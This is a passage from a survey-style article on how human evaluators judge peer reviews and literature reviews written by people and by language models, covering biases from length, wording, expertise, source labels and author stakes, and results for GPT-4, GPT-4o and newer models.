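These papers cover dialogue, summaries and stories as well as scientific texts, and some researchers probably measured agreement without reporting it. The percentages are also approximate. In a check of only five papers, Mei and colleagues' own readers agreed with the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions (kappa 0.51). But errors of that size could hardly explain why so few papers give any measure of uncertainty.

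Human evaluation is also becoming less common in this kind of research. At the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 192 of the 289 papers on long generated texts (66%) included it. In 2025, 351 of 806 did (44%). Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed manually used a language model as a judge, in some cases for qualities that no person had evaluated.

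## What human evaluators respond to besides quality

An evaluator may prefer a review because it is long, reads well or recommends accepting the paper, even if another review would help the author more. Researchers have measured several of these influences separately, and some are strong enough to determine which review an evaluator prefers.

### Length

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues ran a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022 to test whether padding alone makes a review seem better (*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, 2023). They picked one review of each of ten papers and wrote a longer version by hand, taking care not to add anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out in words the scores the reviewer had ticked on the form. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. Each of 458 evaluators then rated one version of one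 review. All were reviewers or meta-reviewers (senior reviewers who oversee the reviewing of several papers), and none had seen the original reviews.

The original reviews averaged 3.73 on a seven-point scale and the padded ones 4.29. The gap was widest for coverage, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. If one randomly chosen evaluator rated the original review and another rated its padded version, the padded version would get the higher rating in 64% of cases, counting ties as half. A win rate in the low sixties could therefore come from length alone if one text is about three times as long as the other. Evaluators who see both texts side by side may spot padding more easily, but the trial did not test this.

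The 0.56 points gained by padding are a large effect compared with the usual differences between reviews. Goldberg and colleagues estimated from their other ratings that the quality evaluators agree on has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so padding would make an average review look better than roughly 77% of the others.

The extra length of a model's review usually adds some substance. Participants in the AAAI trial rated the model reviews more thorough than the human ones, by 0.48 points on a five-point scale, but *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* lists excessive length among the participants' five most frequent complaints. Length could therefore help a model on questions about coverage and hurt it on others.

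Researchers can set the same word limit for human and model reviewers or compare only reviews of similar length. They should set the limit before anyone writes, because shortening a finished review may remove good criticisms. Even then, a limit can penalise a reviewer with more to say, so it helps to report results with and without it.

### Wording

Good wording is harder to separate from quality, since a clear review is easier for an author to act on. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers compared scientific passages with versions a model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions, especially for clarity and excitement. They were split on trustworthiness and authenticity, some clearly favouring the human text and others the model's. These preferences are about wording if the model left the content unchanged.

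A simple precaution is to warn evaluators. Zhao and colleagues told theirs not to give too much weight to fluent prose, treat a high citation count as good coverage, or accept generic remarks about future work as strong suggestions. But evaluators who follow such advice still have to notice when fluency is affecting their choice.

In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared 77 human and 41 model reviews of 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal. Two investigators first rewrote all the reviews in one template, removing bullet points, standard headings and stock openings. Two editors then scored them without knowing the source. The model reviews still scored higher, averaging 13.2 out of 14 against 11.4 for the human reviews, so formatting can't explain the whole preference.

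The investigators knew which reviews came from a model, and this could have affected how they rewrote them. They also aimed to keep the content unchanged, so a longer model review presumably stayed longer. The reviews still contained some clues to who wrote them, since nine human reviews recommended acceptance or minor revision and no model review did.

### Expertise

In an experiment on financial analysis, *Beyond Turing Test* (Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues, 2024), amateurs and experts reached opposite conclusions about GPT-4. The amateurs were eight students with a background in finance, and the experts were five professionals with more than five years in the industry. Participants read a neutral summary of a company's conference call with analysts. They then read either a professional analyst's report on the call or an analysis by GPT-4, and rated it from 1 to 5.

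| Evaluators | Convincing: GPT-4 | Convincing: analysts | Useful: GPT-4 | Useful: analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.13 | 3.22 | 4.06 | 3.43 |
| Professionals | 2.80 | 3.48 | 2.84 | 3.65 |

The professionals rated GPT-4's grammar nearly as high as the analysts' (3.65 against 3.78), so they must have objected to something else, probably the reasoning. But there were only five of them, and they often disagreed (their chance-corrected agreement on usefulness was 0.17). The result also comes from another field and an early model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about reviews written by 2026 models. Still, the result suggests that researchers who recruit non-specialists may give models an advantage.

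In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts and lay readers compared creative writing passages by trained writers and by AI. The experts agreed with one another fairly well on writing quality (kappa 0.41 to 0.67), while the lay readers hardly agreed (0.07 to 0.22). After the researchers trained the AI further on high-quality books, the experts' preference shifted towards it by 44.9% and the lay readers' by only 12.9%. The paper suggests this happened because the training removed clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognise AI text. Experts may reject a model's text partly because of its style, so they could prefer a newer model without these phrases much more often even if its ideas haven't improved.

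Experts also rate padded text higher. In the NeurIPS trial, padding raised meta-reviewers' ratings by 0.39 points and other reviewers' by 0.58, though with only 124 meta-reviewers, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Evaluators matched to a topic can judge the content better, but researchers still have to control for length and style.

### Knowing or guessing the source

In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance* (2024), Livaudais and Iourovitski tested whether evaluators can recognise model reviews and whether knowing that AI might be involved changes their ratings. The study included 60 reviewers and 73 meta-reviewers. People, models or both together wrote the reviews, which covered 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning. The meta-reviewers rated the reviews from 0 to 5. Half of the meta-reviewers learned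 beforehand that AI might be involved and had to identify the AI reviews.

The meta-reviewers correctly identified whether a review was written by a human or AI only 39% of the time. The abstract doesn't include a chance level, but this is poor accuracy whether chance was 50%, for a choice between human and AI, or 33%, with AI-assisted reviews as a third option.

Evaluators who knew that AI might be involved rated the reviews 3.0 on average, while the others rated them 3.7. This gap is larger than most of the differences between the types of review. Human reviews scored 3.3, GPT-4's 3.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet's 3.4, while the best of the combined reviews, written by a person with Livaudais and Iourovitski's own tool, scored 4.2. But the abstract doesn't report whether informed evaluators marked down model reviews more than human ones. If they were stricter with all reviews, the warning would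 have little effect on a comparison between two texts. The analysis also treats reviews of the same manuscript as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Knowing that AI is involved can also affect the people who write the reviews. Human reviews scored 3.6 when the researchers had told the reviewers that AI might augment their reviews, and 3.2 when the reviewers did not know. An experiment whose reviewers know that a model is involved may therefore get better human reviews than a journal normally would.

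*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 69 readers who had a background in machine learning. They rated paper abstracts that a person had written, that a model had written from the full paper, or that a model had edited. About half of the readers knew the source, and the rest had to guess. They were right in 35 of 98 guesses, about what chance would give with three options, and they attributed 20 of the 33 fully model-written abstracts to a person. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by 2026 standards.

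Knowing the source changed how much readers trusted each kind of abstract. The table gives average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, model-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Readers trusted model-written abstracts more than the others when the source was hidden, and less than the others when they knew it. Each average comes from about 35 ratings, so the order within either condition could easily be due to chance. But a label that raises trust in human text without changing trust in model text would bias a comparison in favor of the human text.

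Disclosure raised ratings here, while the warning in Livaudais and Iourovitski's study lowered them. This may be because a vague warning makes readers suspect every text, whereas a definite label removes suspicion from the human ones. The readers who had to guess thought a model had written or edited 18 of the 32 human abstracts. Telling evaluators in a blind comparison that some texts are by AI could have the same effect as the vague warning.

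Other results also suggest that evaluators respond more to a text's label than to the text itself. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) paid some researchers to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference and others to accept or reject the edited abstracts. The reviewers did not know whether a model or a person had written the first draft, and their decisions did not depend on which it was. Hazra and colleagues also cite an experiment on German theses in which evaluators favoured text labelled as human-written even when the label was wrong.

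These experiments use abstracts or theses, and readers may find it easier to recognise the source of a full review. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), authors accused the writers of 58 ICLR 2026 reviews of using AI. A detection program classified 86.2% of these reviews as fully AI-generated and 3.4% as fully human. If the program is reliable and the authors hadn't used one themselves, they mostly recognised AI text correctly. But the figure doesn't show how many AI reviews they missed. Text from the newest models may also be harder to recognise. In *Confidence without consensus?*, a 2026 study of urology abstracts, reviewers judged Claude's abstracts nearly as human as those written by people.

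Evaluators may still guess the source of a text when it is hidden, so researchers can ask them afterwards who they think wrote each text and check whether the preference holds among those who guessed wrong. To measure the effect of the label directly, researchers can also label the same review as human for half of the evaluators and as AI for the other half. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, know of no study that has tested whether a paper's statement about its use of AI, on its own, changes a human reviewer's rating. Their experiment used AI reviewers, all of which gave lower ratings on average when the statement attributed all the work to AI.

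### What authors and editors have at stake

Authors know their paper better than anyone, but they also want it accepted, so they may favour positive reviews. To measure this bias, Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and one rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and people other than the authors had rated them within a point of each other. The authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on a seven-point scale. Evaluators with no stake in the paper showed no strong trend of this kind.

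Suppose human reviewers recommend rejecting 70% of papers and a model only 30%, and their reviews are equally good. The authors' bias alone would put the model ahead by 0.4 × 1.41, or about 0.56 points, as much as padding did. A model stricter than the human reviewers would be rated lower for the same reason. When Leysen and colleagues had several models rate 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% at least a weak accept, and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 7%.

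Removing the recommendation helps only if researchers remove it from both the human and the model reviews. The AAAI model reviews had no scores or recommendations, so authors whose papers were rejected had more reason to resent the human reviewers. Authors favoured the model reviews more strongly than committee members did. But authors whose papers were accepted also found the model reviews more thorough than the human ones, so disappointment can't fully explain the preference.

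An author may also prefer the review that creates less work. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that this could distort authors' judgements, but considers a long review that misses the central scientific issues far worse. Journals usually require authors to reply to every comment, and Li describes a model review with more than 30 points. The AAAI authors did not have to reply to the model's points, so they could use the good ones and ignore the rest. This probably made them judge the model more favourably than journal authors would.

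*How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026) surveyed authors who had less at stake. The human reviews came from Review Commons, which reviews preprints without accepting or rejecting them, and the authors received the AI review only after the human ones. The 109 authors who gave ratings still preferred the human reviews on five of seven qualities and rated the two about equally on clarity and politeness. However, they knew which review was the AI's, and they compared it with the combined comments of usually three people.

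An editor has no paper to defend but may not have read the submission closely. An editor who hasn't can see whether a criticism is specific and well explained, but often can't tell whether it is true or whether the review misses the main flaw. This favours whichever reviewer, human or model, makes more mistakes that sound plausible. In the AAAI survey, participants judged the model reviews somewhat more likely than the human ones to contain technical errors, and 49.4% of the committee members who answered agreed that the model had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. An editor who only skimmed the paper would miss many of these problems and rate the model too highly.

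The remedy is to give evaluators the paper and enough time, as Kim and colleagues did, or to ask people with different stakes about the same reviews. Alahdab, Franco and colleagues plan to ask both editors and submitting authors at four medical journals (*Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*). An editor will score the human and model reviews, and the authors will give their opinion of the same reviews after the first decision on their paper. If editors and authors prefer the same kind of review, neither the authors' interests nor the editors' haste is likely to explain the preference.

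### What a controlled preference can show

A consistent preference shows that specialists find the content of one text more useful if the two texts are similar in length and format, and if the evaluators are qualified, have no stake, have read the paper, and cannot see the source or verdict. There is some evidence that such judgements track quality. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older study in which reviewers received an invented manuscript with known flaws and editors rated their reviews. The ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws the reviewer had found.

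Individual judgements are noisy. When two evaluators at NeurIPS 2022 rated the same two reviews and neither gave both reviews the same score, they disagreed about which was better around 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random ratings.

More evaluators would average out random noise in their choices, but not the errors they all share. If they are comparing two reviews and neither mentions a serious flaw that they haven't noticed themselves, the flaw won't affect their choice. They may also all accept a false criticism that would take days to check.

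A preference also doesn't show that the text led to better work. In the financial experiment, participants predicted whether the company's share price would rise or fall, first after reading the neutral summary and again after reading the analysis. The professionals' accuracy fell from 61% to 45% after they read the analysis, and the students' fell from 61% to 46%. These figures combine the analysts' reports with GPT-4's, and the researchers had selected cases in which the analysis changed a forecasting program's answer, so the figures don't show which source did more harm. But the professionals had given the analysts' reports a fairly good 3.65 for usefulness. For peer review, researchers could test the effect directly by giving authors either a human or a model review at random and having other specialists judge the revised papers.

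## Reviews by GPT-4 and GPT-4o against reviews by experts

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model whose reviews researchers compared with expert reviews on a large scale, and from 2024 many used GPT-4o instead. In some studies the models did about as well as a single expert, and in others they did clearly worse. In one small sample from a medical journal, an editor rated the models' reviews much higher than the experts' reviews.

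### Against a merged review and against a single one

GPT-4o faced its toughest test in *Abstract2Appendix*, where Li and colleagues compared its reviews with merged reviews from three to six experts. It won about half of the comparisons under one model judge and just over a third under the other. A model exactly as good as each expert would beat the best of three only 25% of the time, and the best of six only 14%. So if the merged review was at least as good as the best review that went into it, GPT-4o did better under both judges than a model only as good as each expert would have.

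The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o reviewed better than the individual experts, because GPT-4 may have dropped or blurred an important point when merging their reviews, making the result worse than the best single review. Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether merged reviews are good training material, and a small model trained on 2,000 samples did improve by 2.6% on a test of questions about scientific papers. Testing whether human expertise caused the improvement would require training a second copy of the model on GPT-4o's own reviews.

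Tyser, Segev and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Review Systems*, compared reviewers more fairly. They took human reviews from OpenReview, a website where several AI conferences publish their reviews, and had four models review papers too. For each of 150 papers, they drew two of these five reviewers at random, counting the humans as one. Five experts then chose the better review without knowing who had written either. Tyser and colleagues also repeated the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

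They turned the choices into Bradley–Terry ratings, in which a reviewer rated *d* points higher wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). The experts' choices gave GPT-4 Turbo (the version of 9 April 2024) a rating of 0.558 and the human reviewers 0.501. The table shows each model's chance of beating a human review, calculated from these ratings.

| Model | Chance of beating a human review, experts judging | Chance of beating a human review, GPT-4 Turbo judging |
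|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51% | 51% |
| Command R+ | 44% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% | 47% |
| Gemini Pro | 26% | 28% |

The experts therefore considered GPT-4 Turbo and a single human reviewer practically equal. But with ten pairings, the two were compared directly on only about 15 of the 150 papers. The ratings also draw on results against the other reviewers, but if each paper received one vote, GPT-4 Turbo's true chance of beating the human reviewer could still be roughly 36% to 67%. Some of the human reviews may also have been partly written by a model. Tyser and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of the ICLR 2024 reviews had AI assistance.

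A near tie also fits the ratings by Livaudais and Iourovitski's meta-reviewers, who put GPT-4's reviews only slightly below the human ones. But the models of early 2024 differed a lot. Gemini Pro would have lost about three out of four comparisons with a human reviewer, so a study that used it instead would have reached a very different conclusion about language models.

### The first studies of GPT-4

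Robertson (2023), in *GPT4 is Slightly Helpful for Peer-Review Assistance*, had already compared how helpful ten participants found human and GPT-4 reviews. The average ratings were identical, as Wu and colleagues report in their survey, but the ratings of GPT-4's reviews varied more. A study with ten participants can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a substantial advantage for either side. Robertson called the findings preliminary and suggested using larger samples and studying how well the model handles a paper's low-level details.

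The greater variation could mean that GPT-4 wrote both very good and very poor reviews, or that the participants disagreed about what makes a review helpful. Ten participants are too few to tell which. In the AAAI trial three years later, the ratings of human reviews varied more.

A much larger study by Liang and colleagues at Stanford followed in October 2023. They had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from 15 *Nature*-family journals and 1,709 ICLR papers, and measured how many of its points a human reviewer of the same paper had also raised. For the *Nature*-family papers, GPT-4's overlap with a human reviewer was 30.85%, while two human reviewers overlapped by 28.58%. For ICLR, the figures were 39.23% and 35.25%. In an article on the study, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes GPT-4 as comparable to humans by these metrics.

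High overlap doesn't necessarily mean a good review, because a reviewer who sticks to the most obvious points will share more of them with others. GPT-4's slightly higher figure could therefore reflect a lack of original criticisms. It could also have come from remarks that fit any paper, but when Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments with human reviews of other papers, the overlap almost disappeared, so GPT-4 must have been responding to the specific paper. The measure doesn't show whether the other 70% of its points were fresh insights or mistakes.

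GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as human reviewers did, and on its novelty about a tenth as often. Liang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 often struggled to criticise the design of a method in depth.

In a separate survey, 308 researchers in AI and computational biology submitted their own papers and received GPT-4's comments. *Large language models show potential to provide feedback on research papers* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that 50.3% found the feedback helpful. Stanford HAI adds that 82% considered it more beneficial than feedback from at least some human reviewers. Doing better than some reviewers is a low bar, because most researchers who have published several papers can remember an unhelpful review.

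These researchers also knew that the comments came from GPT-4, and they compared the comments with their general experience of peer review. The survey therefore shows that many authors would welcome such feedback, especially if they would otherwise get none before submitting, but not whether they would have preferred it to an expert's review of the same paper.

### What experts found wrong with the reviews

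For *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024), 40 senior researchers in language technology checked human and model reviews passage by passage and noted what was wrong with each deficient passage. Their notes show where models fall short much better than an overall preference does.

The human reviews were mostly sound. Inaccurate summaries of the paper made up 5.75% of the deficient passages and 0.36% of all passages, so about 6% of all passages were deficient in some way. Inaccurate summaries were about half as common in the models' reviews, and the models never copied a summary from the paper or wrote one that was too short, as some human reviewers did.

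The models' criticisms and praise were less reliable. Of the deficient passages in their reviews, 30.49% were out of scope, for example because they asked for work that the paper never set out to do. Human reviewers make this mistake too, but it was the models' most common one. Authors may then waste effort on an additional experiment that a better reviewer wouldn't have requested.

The experts also compared the strengths that models listed for accepted papers with the human reviews of those papers. In 34.5% of cases, a human reviewer had questioned the supposed strength. The models also praised the writing of every paper as clear and easy to follow, even when the human experts agreed that it wasn't, so an author can't learn from this praise whether the writing is clear.

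*Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for GPT-4o in a larger sample of 1,683 papers and 6,495 expert reviews. The researchers counted the distinct entities that each review mentions, such as methods, datasets and concepts, as a rough measure of how specific it is. For good ICLR 2025 papers, GPT-4o mentioned 15.74% more entities than human reviewers when describing strengths and 59.42% fewer when describing weaknesses.

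GPT-4o also barely adjusted its reviews to the quality of the paper. Human reviewers mentioned about 50% more entities for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o mentioned only 5.7% more. Counting entities doesn't measure whether a criticism is correct, and a reviewer can pad a list of weaknesses with names. But padding alone probably doesn't explain why human reviewers mentioned so many more entities for weak papers.

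### Two studies of medical papers

Medical editors have long used the Review Quality Instrument to assess reviewers. It has eight questions about a review, each answered on a five-point scale. Alahdab and colleagues had an experienced editor apply it to 35 reviews of five submissions to *The BMJ*. Each submission had two human reviews and one from each of five models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash). All the models received the same single prompt.

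The editor rated the model reviews considerably higher on three of the questions. The last column gives the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation, and values above 0.8 are usually considered large.

| Quality rated | Models, mean (SD) | Humans, mean (SD) | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies strengths and weaknesses | 4.12 (0.53) | 2.70 (0.95) | 2.1 |
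| Useful comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures | 3.72 (0.79) | 1.80 (0.63) | 2.6 |
| Constructiveness | 4.00 (0.58) | 3.00 (1.05) | 1.4 |

These differences are very large, but they come from only five papers. The reported significance tests (P = .004 or lower) treat all 35 reviews as independent, although each paper had seven reviews and one person gave all the ratings. If each paper counts once, a simple sign test would give P = .06 even if the models won on all five. The averages also combine five models, so they don't show how well GPT-4o did alone.

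The largest difference was on writing and presentation, which matter less for a medical journal than whether the conclusions hold. Busy specialists often skip such comments on purpose. The planned sample of 200 submissions to four journals should give much more precise results. A second editor will also rate the reviews to show how much the scores depend on one person's taste.

Rajakumar, Sankaran, Ashok and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Peer review in the age of artificial intelligence*. They compared human and ChatGPT reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, another journal from the same publisher. The human reports raised more detailed and more varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen papers for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

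The two results may be compatible. A polite, orderly review that covers every part of a paper will score well on a questionnaire, even if its points are unspecific. A human reviewer who writes two pages solely about a flaw in the sampling would score poorly on several questions but contribute more detail. The number of reports also matters, because several people reviewing an article will raise more varied points than one ChatGPT report.

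Rajakumar and colleagues' study is stronger on sample size, with 119 articles to the other study's five. But "ChatGPT" is a product that has run on many different models since 2022, so a result from 2026 may describe a much older model.

### Recommendations that are too favourable

The early models were much more lenient than human reviewers. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compares the first recommendations of human reviewers, ChatGPT and Gemini for 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology-related journals.

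| Recommendation | Human reviewers | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.67% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| Accept with minor revisions | 3.33% | 30.00% | 66.33% |
| Accept with major revisions | 22.67% | 68.00% | 31.33% |
| Reject | 73.33% | 2.00% | 2.00% |

Both models recommended revision for nearly every manuscript. *Revolutionizing Peer Review* compares human and ChatGPT-4 reports on 198 manuscripts. ChatGPT-4 never recommended rejection and mostly asked for minor revisions. The human reviewers also disagreed with each other, but they used the whole range of recommendations.

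Authors would also rate such lenient reviews more highly. If they favoured positive reviews as strongly as the NeurIPS 2022 authors did, the gap of 71 percentage points in rejections would give the models a lead of about one point on a seven-point scale, even if the models' reviews were no better.

*OpenReviewer* reports that GPT-4o rated 400 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025 more leniently than human reviewers did. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average rating was 5.4 from human reviewers, 7.7 from GPT-4o (the 20 November 2024 version) and 7.6 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's ratings also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 1.2 for the human reviewers.

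This happened even though all the models received ICLR's review form and guidelines based on those for its reviewers. But Llama-OpenReviewer-8B, a much smaller model that the same researchers had trained on 79,000 expert reviews, gave an average rating of exactly 5.4. It matched at least one human reviewer's rating for 55.5% of the papers, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4o. A language model can therefore avoid excessive praise.

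A realistic average rating doesn't prove good judgement, though. The trained model's ratings differed from the human average for the same paper by 0.96 points on average. If the human ratings roughly follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation, someone who gave every paper 5.4 without reading it would also be off by about 0.96 points. GPT-4o's average error was 2.34 points, almost exactly the 2.3 points by which it overrated papers in general, so subtracting a constant from its ratings would remove most of its error.

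Tyser and colleagues got realistic scores from GPT-4 without any such training. They gave it the review form, the instructions for reviewers and senior reviewers, the code of ethics and the previous year's statistics, and its scores then had a distribution similar to the human one. The statistics, which showed how rarely reviewers give an 8, probably made the difference, because GPT-4o also had a form and guidelines and still gave scores that were far too high.

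### The prompt or the model

In most of these studies, researchers gave a model one prompt and used its first answer. Wu and colleagues attribute many of the overly positive and generic reviews to this method, called zero-shot prompting because the model gets no examples or special training for the task. If they are right, the early results reflect careless use of GPT-4 more than its abilities.

There's good evidence that changing how a model is used can reduce generic comments. The standard complaint is that model reviews suggest things like "add more experiments on more datasets", which is nearly always possible and seldom helpful. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) kept GPT-4 as the model but divided the paper among several copies of it, which exchanged messages. Some copies specialised in a single aspect, such as the experiments or the clarity of the text, and in a last step the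 system revised or removed weak comments.

Users rated 3.7 of this system's comments per paper as good, compared with 1.7 when a single copy of GPT-4 wrote all the comments and 0.3 with Liang and colleagues' method. The share of generic comments fell from 60% to 29%. The twelvefold difference between this system and Liang and colleagues' method, which use the same model, is larger than most of the differences between models and human experts. Half of the researchers in Liang and colleagues' survey found the feedback helpful, although by the stricter standard of D'Arcy and colleagues' users, it would rarely have contained one good comment.

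Part of the problem was that GPT-4 couldn't read the whole paper. In Liang and colleagues' study, it received about the first 6,500 tokens, roughly half of a typical *Nature*-family article, and couldn't see the figures. A reviewer in that position will ask for things that are on the missing pages. Chamoun and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Focused Feedback Generation for Scientific Writing Assistance*, saw the same mistake in their pilot studies, where models suggested adding information that was already in another paragraph.

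More specific questions also help. Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, found that GPT-4 did better when they asked it to do one thing, such as identify errors, than when they asked for a review. The same is plausibly true of human reviewers, and many journals give them a list of questions for that reason. But someone has to know what to ask, because a model told to look for errors in a proof won't report that the authors tested their method on the wrong kind of patients.

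The prompt is a less likely explanation for the models' weak criticism of methods. *Mind the Blind Spots*, by Shin and colleagues, tests whether models criticise the same things as experts, and *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of AI in scientific work, also reports the results. Shin and colleagues labelled each comment by the part of the research it was about (the target) and the quality it assessed (the aspect), then compared models and experts in two ways.

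The first measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how differently models and experts distribute their comments over targets and aspects, with 0 meaning no difference. The second shows whether a model raises the same combinations of target and aspect as the experts. It is the F1 score,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the model's combinations that the experts also raised and *R* is the share of the experts' combinations that the model found. A perfect match gives 1.

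| Model | Difference in focus | Match on strengths (F1) | Match on weaknesses (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.082 | 0.342 | 0.354 |
| GPT-4o trained on reviews | 0.022 | 0.280 | 0.322 |
| o1 | 0.097 | 0.318 | 0.388 |

Training GPT-4o on reviews made its focus much more like the experts', but it then made the same points as they did less often. It had apparently learned what reviewers usually complain about without getting better at finding what was wrong with a given paper. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, was not trained on reviews. The weaknesses it identified in papers matched those the experts identified better than either version of GPT-4o's did, although its general focus was the least similar to theirs.

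This suggests that GPT-4o's difficulty with weaknesses was at least partly a limit of the model, and that stronger reasoning reduces the difficulty. The evidence is modest, since the improvement from 0.354 to 0.388 is small and a match on target and aspect doesn't mean two criticisms are the same. No reviewer could get close to a perfect score, because experts often raise different points from one another.

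How well GPT-4 detects a flaw also depends on the kind of flaw. Tyser and colleagues inserted errors or shortcomings into papers and compared GPT-4's reviews from before and after the change. GPT-4 was good at detecting exaggerated claims but not failures to follow expected norms. A reader can often spot an exaggerated claim by comparing the abstract with the results, but has to know the field to notice that a paper leaves out a step everyone in that field considers necessary.

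### What newer models have overtaken

In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's criticisms held up better than those of the top-rated human reviewers, so it is no longer true in general that models can't criticise research as well as experts. GPT-5.2 worked as an agent, so the improvement over GPT-4 comes from both a better model and a better way of using it. Its context window could also hold a whole manuscript, which removes the most obvious cause of GPT-4's needless requests.

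Some newer models are still lenient reviewers, but others are not. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected most of Guo's ICLR submissions, which GPT-4o would have been very unlikely to do. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in the same year as Claude Opus 5.5, approved nearly every paper in Leysen and colleagues' experiment.

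## Literature reviews and research answers by experts and by models

In 2024, experts who compared short answers to research questions preferred human answers to GPT-4o's, but they preferred GPT-4o's once it could search for papers. In a later comparison of literature reviews, experts preferred the human drafts to every model's, including those of much newer models that could search. Lack of access to papers therefore explains some of the models' disadvantage, but probably not all of it.

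### The contest between literature reviews

Zhao and colleagues took the topics for *LitReview Arena* from surveys, which are published reviews of a research area. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scientific papers, for survey-style papers on AI from 2022 to 2025 with more than 50 citations, and found over 3,000. A language model reduced each survey to a short topic, such as "validation metrics in medical image analysis", and the systems had to write a literature review on that topic.

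Of the nine general systems tested, four were agents: GPT-5.2, OpenAI Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Alibaba's Qwen Deep Research. The other five, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 235B, wrote their drafts directly. The 105 experts made about 3,000 judgements, each time answering the same five questions that the dopamine expert answered. They could follow up citations and search for papers while judging.

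The human drafts came first on all five questions. On overall usefulness, they won 696 of 904 decisive matches, and the systems won the other 23.0%. In the body of the paper, Zhao and colleagues give that figure as the result for "non-human systems" in general, which confirms that it is an average over strong and weak systems. If the matches were spread evenly, each system had about 100 matches against the human drafts, so even a direct count of GPT-5.2's wins would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

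### Finding papers or making sense of them

The table shows how far the systems trailed the human drafts in rating points, and GPT-5.2's chance of winning a match according to those ratings.

| Question | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2's chance of winning | Average agent | Average model writing directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 155 | 29% | 649 | 1,056 |
| Support for claims | 29 | 46% | 438 | 781 |
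| Structure | 180 | 26% | 361 | 716 |
| Research suggestions | 249 | 19% | 361 | 755 |
| Overall usefulness | 220 | 22% | 487 | 948 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the systems' biggest remaining problem is making sense of the papers they find. A good review has to show how the parts of a field relate and which important questions are still open, and they think more searching won't be enough for this. GPT-5.2's results fit this conclusion fairly well. It nearly matched the human drafts on support for claims and trailed them most on research suggestions, although it trailed by almost as much on coverage as on structure.

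The other eight systems don't fit this pattern, because each trailed the human drafts by more on coverage than on structure or research suggestions. Sonar Deep Research scored highest of any system on research suggestions, where it was 199 points behind the human drafts, but it was 612 points behind on coverage.

The gaps are also hard to compare across questions, because experts agreed much more often on coverage (83%) than on structure (64%) or on claims and suggestions (56% each). Frequent disagreement narrows the gaps between ratings, so part of the larger gap on coverage may mean that experts found coverage easier to judge. GPT-5.2's near tie on support for claims may also partly reflect how hard support is to judge. Checking whether a citation supports a sentence takes time, and experts who don't check will often split their votes.

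Zhao and colleagues also compared how the ten competitors ranked on each question. The ranking on overall usefulness had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking on structure and 0.90 with the ranking on coverage. They take this as evidence that experts care more about organisation than about the number of papers. But most of the difference between the two correlations comes from Grok 4, OpenAI Deep Research and Qwen Deep Research, whose coverage ratings are within 24 points of each other. If the order of these three on coverage were reversed, the correlation for coverage would be 0.98.

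In the two comparisons that the paper describes in detail, the draft with the better structure lost. One is the dopamine comparison, and the other is about validation metrics in medical imaging. In the imaging comparison, the expert preferred the structure of one draft, which arranged the metrics along clear lines, but found the other draft more useful overall. That draft went through the metrics more or less in sequence, but it covered more of them and explained how the choice of metric affects clinical risk. Zhao and colleagues may have picked these examples because the votes were split, so they don't show what usually happens.

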